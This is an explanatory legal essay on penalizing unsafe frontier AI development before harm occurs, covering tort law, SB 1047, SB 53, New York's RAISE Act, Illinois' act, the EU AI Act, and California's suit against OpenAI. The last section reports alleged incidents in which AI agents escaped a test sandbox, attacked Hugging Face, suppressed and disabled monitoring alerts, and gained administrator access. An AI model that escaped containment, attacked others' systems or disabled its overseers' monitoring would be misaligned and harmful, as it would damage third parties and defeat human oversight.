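# Penalizing unreasonable risk creation by AI developers before any harm occurs

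## What does it mean to penalize a risk before anyone is hurt?

Pre-harm enforcement is legal action by the state against unsafe conduct before that conduct has injured anyone. Health inspectors use it to close restaurants, and police officers use it to arrest drunk drivers who have hit nobody. Lawmakers in the United States have recently tried to extend the approach to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of the accidents they worry about would be very large, and ordinary accident law applies only after an accident has happened.

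Statutes generally call these companies frontier developers and identify them by computing power, cost or revenue. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

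These laws aim to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or injury or very large property damage, though each defines it differently. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm" and set the property threshold at $500 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

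### A dangerous test that ends well

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's researchers test what a new model can do by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures, spreads to millions of machines and does a great deal of damage, which the company may well have to pay for.

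Now suppose that the worm never finds the flaw. The researchers delete the worm at the end of the week, and an engineer notices the flaw a month later. The company still took the same chance with other people's computers, but nobody lost anything.

The owners of those computers have no claim in negligence, the tort (or civil wrong) that covers most accidents. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) explains that a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant's careless conduct breached the duty, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. The lucky company owed a duty to everyone it foreseeably put at risk, and it probably breached that duty when it ran the test behind a faulty barrier. But the owners suffered no injury, so they cannot prove harm or causation. A federal appeals court wrote "No injury, no tort" in a case about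 defective tires, and had earlier called speeding "wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured."

The rule applies even when the danger is serious and the carelessness is obvious. Adar and Perry give the example of Michael Buckley, a railroad pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. Buckley sued while he was still healthy, seeking compensation for his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. Adar and Perry add that he could not have used negligence law to stop the exposure while it was happening, either. Oregon's highest court similarly ruled against a smoker who sued a tobacco company over her increased risk of lung cancer.

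Courts have made some exceptions, usually by finding a different harm that has already happened. Some will compensate a person for severe distress if the defendant's carelessness put her in physical danger, for the cost of medical monitoring, or (in malpractice cases) for a lost chance of recovery. These exceptions seem unlikely to help in the worm case, where the owners never knew of the danger and spent nothing to avoid it.

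Adar and Perry think the harm requirement is a mistake. They point out that breach comes before harm, so the law already treats the careless act as a wrong when it occurs but offers no remedy for it. They would let the endangered person sue immediately. This would overturn what they call an almost universal convention, which for now still applies to AI developers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that negligence and related tort doctrines will largely govern the field until legislatures put something else in place. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best of the available liability rules but concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own.

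### What a statute can change

A legislature can define a wrong so that it doesn't require injury. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a safety regulation that requires sprinklers in hotels. A hotel breaks the rule as soon as it takes in guests without sprinklers, and it pays a fine whether or not a fire ever breaks out.

A statute that required reasonable care in containing AI models would apply to the worm test in the same way. The company would break the law when it started the test, and its good luck afterwards would be no defence. The state would bring the case, so no computer owner would have to come forward. In the United States, the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, usually brings such cases.

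Shavell calls the hotel's fine an act-based sanction, meaning one that punishes dangerous conduct whether or not harm follows. Tort damages are a harm-based sanction because the defendant owes them only after harm has happened. The state can also step in earlier than either, for example by refusing to let a nuclear power plant operate. Which of these works best depends largely on what the state knows about the danger and how much the defendant could afford to pay.

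The state's two main tools are the civil penalty and the injunction. A civil penalty is a sum that the defendant pays to the state for breaking a law. It doesn't require a criminal conviction or depend on any victim's loss, so it can apply before anyone is hurt, when there is no loss for damages to compensate. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court can issue one after a dangerous act or to prevent one, and can combine it with a penalty. Shavell classes injunctions as a private remedy, such as a neighbour might seek against the owner of ferocious dogs, but legislatures often let attorneys general seek them too.

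Even when a developer can breach a duty without injuring anyone, the penalty may depend partly on injury, as it did in SB 1047. The attorney general could have sought an injunction against a violation that hurt no one, but the bill's main civil penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The company might therefore have broken the law with its uneventful worm test without owing any penalty.

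Such a statute forbids *unreasonable* risk: a risk that a reasonable developer would not impose, given how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how burdensome the risk would be to reduce. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, defines it as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable," which is accurate but circular. Weighing those three factors gives the term its content. Negligence law requires people to look for foreseeable risks and keep them at a tolerable level. It has never required them to avoid all risk, as Adar and Perry stress. If closing the hole in the worm test would have taken an afternoon, and the worm could have crippled millions of machines, even a small chance of escape was probably too much. If the worm was feeble and could run only on the laboratory's own machines, the same hole might have been acceptable.

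### Drunk driving and reckless endangerment

The law already penalizes some risks before anyone is hurt. California has two sets of drunk-driving offences, which the California Highway Patrol (2019) lists in a history of the provisions. One is act-based and makes it unlawful to drive under the influence of alcohol. The other, an aggravated offence under Section 23153 of the California Vehicle Code (2023), is harm-based and applies when a drunk driver also breaks a traffic rule or neglects a legal duty while driving, and by doing so injures somebody else.

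Most drunk drivers get home safely. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimates from a survey that American adults drove after drinking too much about 125 million times in 2020. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers killed 13,524 people in 2022. These figures suggest roughly one death for every 9,000 drives, though the years differ and the survey relies on people's own reports. Drunk driving is illegal even when no one is hurt, although the CDC says police catch only a small portion of drunk drivers. Legislatures also set a limit of 0.08% alcohol in the blood, so prosecutors don't have to argue about how much alcohol is too much, whereas a duty of reasonable care has no numerical limit.

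Reckless endangerment is closer to the worm test, because the offence covers dangerous conduct of any kind. In *People v. Chrysler* (1995), the New York Court of Appeals considered a man who had held his former girlfriend by the hair, put a loaded handgun a couple of inches from her temple and cocked it. He set the gun down after she pleaded with him. The court rejected his lawyers' argument that he could not be guilty because he never fired. The statute, the judges wrote, "criminalizes the risk alone," and any sudden movement could have set the gun off. A year earlier, in *People v. Galatro* (1994), the same court allowed a charge against two men accused of leaving a third unconscious on a busy Brooklyn street. The charge was allowed even though bystanders soon came to his aid, because the risk existed from the moment he lay in the road. The judges also cited an industrial case in which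 the defendants had allowed workers to clean a petroleum tank without adequate ventilation and near sources of ignition.

The risk does have to be real. In a case that the *Chrysler* judges distinguished, a man aimed at the windshield of an occupied police car and pulled the trigger, but a jammed cartridge kept the gun from firing. The New York court held that he had not committed reckless endangerment in the first degree, because a gun that could not fire created no grave risk of death. On that reasoning, the company in the worm test created a punishable risk only if the worm could have got through the hole, however careless the researchers had been. A legislature drafting a civil duty might prefer to judge the company by what it knew, or should have known, when the test began.

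Reckless endangerment is also a crime, so the defendant must have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarded it. A company can breach a civil duty of reasonable care even if it never noticed the risk.

### To be safe, to keep to the plan, to tell the truth

People who argue about AI safety laws often conflate three duties that a developer may have: to be safe, to follow its own published safety plan, and to report truthfully. Real disputes tend to mix them. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. Within a few pages, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses OpenAI of testing models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, failing to comply with its own internal policies,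 and misleading the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The duty to be safe concerns the danger itself. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release or use a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That ban did not cover training or "reasonable evaluation," so it might not have applied to the worm test. The bill's second safety duty might have applied, because it required developers to take reasonable care, before training began, to keep their models from posing such risks.

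A developer's duty to follow its safety framework depends on what the developer put in it. A safety framework is a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk (SB 1047 called it a "safety and security protocol"), and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework to test computer worms only on machines with no outside connection, running the test on a connected machine is a violation. If the framework doesn't cover worms, the same test may violate nothing. A company can also violate its framework without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a redundant check it had promised to perform.

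The duty to report truthfully covers what the company tells the public and the state. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company violates this rule if it advertises airtight containment while knowing about the hole, but not if it openly admits that its containment is weak, even though the worm is equally dangerous in both cases.

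A legislature can attach a civil penalty to any of these three duties without waiting for an injury. But only a penalty for breaching the duty to be safe penalizes risk itself. The other two penalize a broken commitment or a false statement, which may or may not accompany real danger. Such a breach can still help prove that the danger existed. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol and how faithfully it had followed it, but neither would have been conclusive.

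SB 53 penalizes large frontier developers for failing to publish or transmit required documents, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents, or departing from their own frameworks. It does not penalize creating an unreasonable risk. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models," but it set no penalty for failing to take such care.

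## Which AI laws punish unsafe development when nobody has been hurt?

Suppose a developer's own tests show its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company releases the model anyway, behind a filter its engineers know is weak, and nobody misuses it in the next six months. SB 53 does not penalize the release itself. Other laws and bills have gone further, though later versions of two of them were weaker. The difference is mostly in the enforcement clauses, where a few words determine whether the state can act when nobody has been hurt.

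### SB 1047 and the condition that moved

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have made this release unlawful. Section 22603(c) of the bill as passed banned using or releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied to "covered models," mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, so the virus model is a clear candidate. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place before release.

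Versions of this ban ran through the bill from the spring of 2024 onwards. The remedies for breaking it changed a good deal more.

The 8 April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have required the attorney general to sue anyone reasonably suspected of violating it. The court could then have imposed a civil penalty tied to the cost of developing the model, and the penalty clause did not require harm. But the court could have ordered a developer to stop, or to delete its model, only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety." The state could therefore have fined a company for a harmless violation more easily than it could have stopped one. One reason for a stricter condition on injunctions is that deleting a model that cost $100 million to train is a far more drastic remedy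 than a fine of a fraction of that sum.

The April draft also barred a developer from even starting to train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities could certify this and avoid most of the draft's duties. The final bill had no ban on training and no such exemption. It required a developer, before training, to write a safety and security protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to keep the model from posing unreasonable risks.

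In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tightened the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. The bill had required developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model, which arguably meant only that they had to try their best not to, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee replaced the word with a flat prohibition. The penalty clause still had no harm condition, but the harm condition on other remedies now covered damages and full shutdowns as well as injunctions. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to "harsh penalties" for breaking vague requirements, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to rework the enforcement scheme with the Assembly's judiciary committee.

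The August amendments to SB 1047 came after Anthropic and others had asked for less enforcement before harm. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, writes that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. He says the aim was to avoid "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement." The same amendments removed the harm condition from injunctions, so section 22606 of the final bill in effect moved that condition from injunctions to civil penalties.

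Even after the change, the attorney general could have asked for an injunction against any violation, and for a penalty where the danger was imminent. Some press reports at the time overstated the change by saying that the attorney general could no longer sue a developer before a catastrophe. The state could also have sought a penalty if a violation led to harm short of a catastrophe, such as one injury or some damaged equipment. The requirement to show harm or imminent danger before seeking a penalty protected only developers. A data centre that failed to check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model could have owed a penalty even if its customer turned out to be harmless.

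Still, the amendment made penalties less certain. In the virus case, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the model off the market. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable when truly necessary," and a model that helps novices make viruses would have a fair chance of meeting it. To seek a penalty, the attorney general would have argued that a public model anyone could misuse tomorrow is an imminent risk, and the company would have pointed to six months without an incident. The wording supports either reading, since "imminent" may or may not apply to "threat" as well as to "risk."

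An injunction is also of little use once the dangerous conduct has ended. If the company had withdrawn the model after six months for its own reasons, a court would have had nothing left to stop, but under the April draft the company could still have owed a penalty. The August amendment therefore mattered most for violations that had ended without causing damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to settle these questions.

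### New York passed the ban and then repealed it

New York's legislature approved a very similar ban in June 2025 in the first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The ban was one sentence in a section headed "Transparency requirements": a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Another clause required appropriate safeguards against such a risk before deployment.

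The enforcement clause was broader than SB 1047's. The attorney general could sue for any violation of that section and seek a penalty, an injunction or both. The court would set the penalty based on the severity of the violation. The text did not mention injury or imminent harm, so the company with the virus model would have faced a fine as well as an order to withdraw it, even if the model had hurt nobody in those six months.

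The ban covered only risks of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. When a human criminal used the model to cause the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the criminal's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. "Deploy" included a company's own use of its model, but not training, development or evaluation, so the ban would not have covered a reckless laboratory test like the one with the computer worm.

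Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes for the legislature to pass in the new year. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which would have been 19 March, so the ban seems to have been in force for eight days.

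The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article. The new article omits the old one's ban on deployment at unreasonable risk, its general duty to install appropriate safeguards, and its express power to seek an injunction. The main penalty clause now covers the same four failures as SB 53's, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's online code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

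Readers can easily miss how much the amendments changed the RAISE Act. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists a revenue test for large developers, lower penalties and a later start. It correctly says that the core transparency requirements remain "largely intact" but does not mention that the ban is gone. Some later summaries still describe parts of the first version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold for catastrophe as 100 people, but the amended act uses California's figure of more than 50.

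### California, New York and Illinois enforce the developer's own plan

California had already taken this route with SB 53. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI policy, and the legislature based the new bill on the group's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch." The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, but they have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

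The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, as enacted, requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its review of those mitigations before release, and the risks of using its models internally. New York's amended act covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither legislature specified where a threshold must lie or how strong a mitigation must be.

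Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. An earlier print of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains a framework duty that closely resembles California's. The penalty clause in the final act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, lists the same failures as the other two states' laws and adds failure to have an independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, as Levi and colleagues explain. Once all three laws are fully in force, three attorneys general could sue a developer for the same breach of its own framework.

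None of these penalties requires that anyone be injured. If the company with the virus model had promised in its framework to release such a model only behind a filter that outside experts had failed to break, the release would be a violation on the day it happened. The state would have to prove the promise and the breach, but not how likely an attack was. That is an advantage over a ban on unreasonable risk, which requires a court to judge the danger.

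But the company writes the framework it must follow. If the framework says only that senior managers will weigh risks against benefits before a release, the company complies as long as they do so. All three acts also allow a developer to change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds its own safeguards inconvenient could drop them, release the model the next day, and publish the new framework and its justification three weeks later.

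The truthfulness rules partly close this loophole. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time it releases a new model. If it tested the virus model, found the danger and then published a reassuring summary, it would risk a penalty for making a misleading statement. But it could publish the alarming result and still release the model. The three acts do not penalize a reckless company that is candid about the risk and follows its own plan, even if that plan is weak.

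An attorney general might reply that such a weak plan is not a "compliant document", because the acts require a framework to cover mitigations. That argument would probably work against a framework that omits mitigations, but it looks much weaker against one that covers them badly, given how the committee described SB 53.

All three acts also leave a gap for smaller developers. They forbid any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making false statements about catastrophic risk, and require all of them to report critical safety incidents. But the main penalty clauses cover only *large* frontier developers, which each act defines by revenue. A start-up that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but has few customers has these duties but doesn't face those penalties. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used computing costs instead of revenue and would have covered many such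 firms.

New York and Illinois have one flat ban on developing or operating a frontier model, which applies to any large developer that has not filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. After notice and a hearing, the state agency itself can impose a daily fine for failing to file. In form this resembles a licence, but no official reviews the model's safety before accepting the filing.

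The legislators knew that safety requires more than disclosure. New York's amendment repeats SB 53's finding about "due care," which both texts describe as "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks," a phrase close to negligence law's test of reasonable care. But neither state's penalty clause refers to due care. All three acts also leave other laws in place, so an attorney general who thinks a release was reckless has to look for an older statute or doctrine that covers it.

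### The European Union and Congress

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this class. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic harm and covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights. It also includes risks that arise from a model's development, so the duty could in principle apply to a dangerous test that neither SB 1047's ban nor New York's would have covered.

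The European Commission enforces the Article 55 duties of the EU AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider mitigate it. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to comply with such a request. The Commission can do all of this before anyone is hurt. Under the timetable in the Act's 2024 text, the duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026, while providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

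On its face, the Act covers the virus model, because the company assessed a serious risk, did little to mitigate it and released the model anyway. But Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough or use the word "unreasonable". Providers can show compliance by relying on a code of practice that lets them set many of their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission's cases may therefore come to resemble the American ones, with arguments over whether a company met the criteria it had chosen, though the Commission can also argue that the criteria were too weak.

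In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating on unsafe AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state acts as a "de facto national compliance standard," which suggests that Congress has not set its own. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. All three acts nevertheless provide for future federal rules by allowing state officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard.

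At least one bill in Congress would penalize developers before any harm occurs. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme, and violators would face a daily fine. The bill would not itself forbid deploying a system that had completed the programme with poor results.

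### Which laws reach the risk itself

SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all include a duty concerning the danger a model poses, but only the EU AI Act is now law. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act penalize broken promises, missing documents and false statements, so they cover unreasonable risk only when a developer has promised to avoid it or has misdescribed it.

The California and New York legislatures both passed bans on releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk. California's governor vetoed the ban, and New York's governor signed it only after securing an agreement to amend the law. New York's original text stated the ban in one sentence and allowed penalties for violations even if no harm had occurred. It is unknown how well the bans would have worked, because neither lasted long enough for a court to apply it.

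| Law | Main safety duty | What allows the state to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California), as passed | No use or release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; reasonable care before training | Injunction: any violation. Penalty against a developer: actual harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as first signed | No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm; appropriate safeguards | Any violation, for both penalties and injunctions | Replaced in March 2026 |
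| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; be truthful | Breach of one of those duties, or failure to file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; be truthful | Breach of one of those duties | In force |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | As in SB 53, plus an annual audit | Breach of one of those duties, or failure to file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028 |
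| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Intentional or negligent breach, or failure to comply with a Commission request | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026, under the 2024 timetable |

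## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI over unsafe testing show?

Although SB 53 does not forbid developers to run dangerous tests, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing on 16 November 2026 under a general consumer protection statute and public nuisance law. OpenAI's AI agents had already broken into another company. The BBC reported that the suit appears to be the first by a US state over that incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The case is not purely pre-harm enforcement because of the break-in, but most of Bonta's complaint concerns the danger to everyone else.

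### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of experimental models inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them away from other people's computers. The models were working as agents, able to carry out long tasks with software tools without a person directing each step. Hundreds of these agents escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, tools and data.

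The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the same complaint, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions. According to Boone, OpenAI has said that its agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

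Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it while evaluating the models. Bonta writes that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. If Bonta is right, OpenAI's monitoring missed hundreds of its own agents attacking another company for more than two days. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. On 21 July, OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

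### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state, but the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents broke into another company, does not appear to qualify. The statute defines the term much more narrowly than it sounds. The definition covers loss of control over a model, or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but there is no sign that the attack physically injured anyone or came near the law's thresholds for catastrophe.

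The last category in the definition doesn't depend on injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A prosecutor could argue that this category covers the July attack, since an evaluation of hacking skills is not necessarily designed to provoke deception. But she would have to prove the deception and the increase in catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

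A later event looks like a better fit. According to Boone's description of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because those agents were doing work inside the company, the exception for tests might not apply. The state would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

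SB 53's duties to follow a safety framework and to be truthful might still have applied to the July attack. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Yet the caption of his complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. One likely reason is that SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty for breaches of these duties, but not an order to test more safely. The older laws allow both, and they don't require him to show that OpenAI's lapses involved a risk of catastrophe.

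### The investigation

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. On 30 September, his office served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or other evidence, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models on 25 September and did not resume until 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint.

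Bonta alleges that OpenAI stonewalled. According to the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information," some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

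Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had already made some incidents public, including six disclosed together, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. But Bonta says that OpenAI has withheld detailed information about dozens of others, according to Lecher.

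The public can't tell from that number how serious the 80 incidents were. Some may have been brief escapes that affected nobody. The examples the California Attorney General chose for the complaint are more worrying: attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites, and on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. He also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has yet tested these allegations.

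### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice," as well as misleading advertising. The state has to prove only that a practice fits one of those three adjectives.

A practice is *unlawful* if it breaks some other law. California courts say the statute "borrows" the other law's rules and treats breaking them as unfair competition. The state might rely on California's computer crime statute, but that law's main offences require someone to knowingly access a computer without permission, and OpenAI could answer that it did not know what its agents were doing. The state might also rely on SB 53 if it can show that OpenAI departed from its published framework. It would then have a wider set of remedies than SB 53 itself provides.

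The meaning of *unfair* is less settled. In cases brought on behalf of consumers, some California appeals courts weigh the harm a practice causes against the defendant's reasons for it. Others ask whether the practice violates a public policy stated in a specific law, or whether it causes a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided. The first approach is close to the test for unreasonable risk because it lets a judge compare the danger of a test with its value and with the burden of running it more safely. The second approach would suit OpenAI better. Its lawyers could point out that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained the state's clearest policy against unsafe development.

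A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement and lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. This is probably the easiest of the state's claims to prove, since it depends mostly on comparing what OpenAI published with what it did. It also has the least to do with danger, because a company that had never promised constant oversight could have run the same test without deceiving anyone.

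The attorney general can bring all three versions of the claim without an injured victim. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the statute only if they have lost money or property, but that rule doesn't apply to him.

### Public nuisance

Bonta's other theory is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Judges developed public nuisance law for problems like blocked roads and foul-smelling workshops, which bother a whole neighbourhood even if no one resident has much of a claim. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property because it is injurious to health, offensive to the senses or an obstruction to the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community, a neighbourhood or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time.

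The state therefore has to prove that OpenAI created such a condition or helped to create it, and that the condition affects many people at once. It also has to prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. The California Supreme Court explained both terms in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang that had taken over part of a San Jose neighbourhood. An interference is substantial if an ordinary person would find it seriously offensive or annoying, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. A private citizen would also have to show a special injury, but a public official doesn't.

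As Boone reports, Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The nuisance theory is difficult to apply to harm that has not yet occurred. Hugging Face suffered an actual intrusion, but one company is not a considerable number of persons. If the nuisance is the danger to everyone with a computer connected to the internet, most of the people it affects have so far experienced nothing.

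California's lead paint litigation gives the state some support. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The companies had to pay to inspect homes and make them safe, including homes where no child had been poisoned. The court treated the remedy as a way to remove a hazard before it did further damage. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable."

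But lead paint was already on the walls, and doctors knew what it did to children. The danger from OpenAI's testing is that some future agents may escape and do something worse. OpenAI could cite *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), in which property owners near an airport sued because they feared that tanks of jet fuel would explode. A California appeals court held that fear of a future injury could not by itself support a claim for private nuisance, which protects the use of land. The state would reply that it is suing for a public nuisance, and that more than 80 losses of control are much stronger evidence than the property owners' fear of an explosion.

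Courts in other states have also resisted expanding public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after it sold them. That objection is weaker here because OpenAI was running the test itself, with its own agents in an environment it had built.

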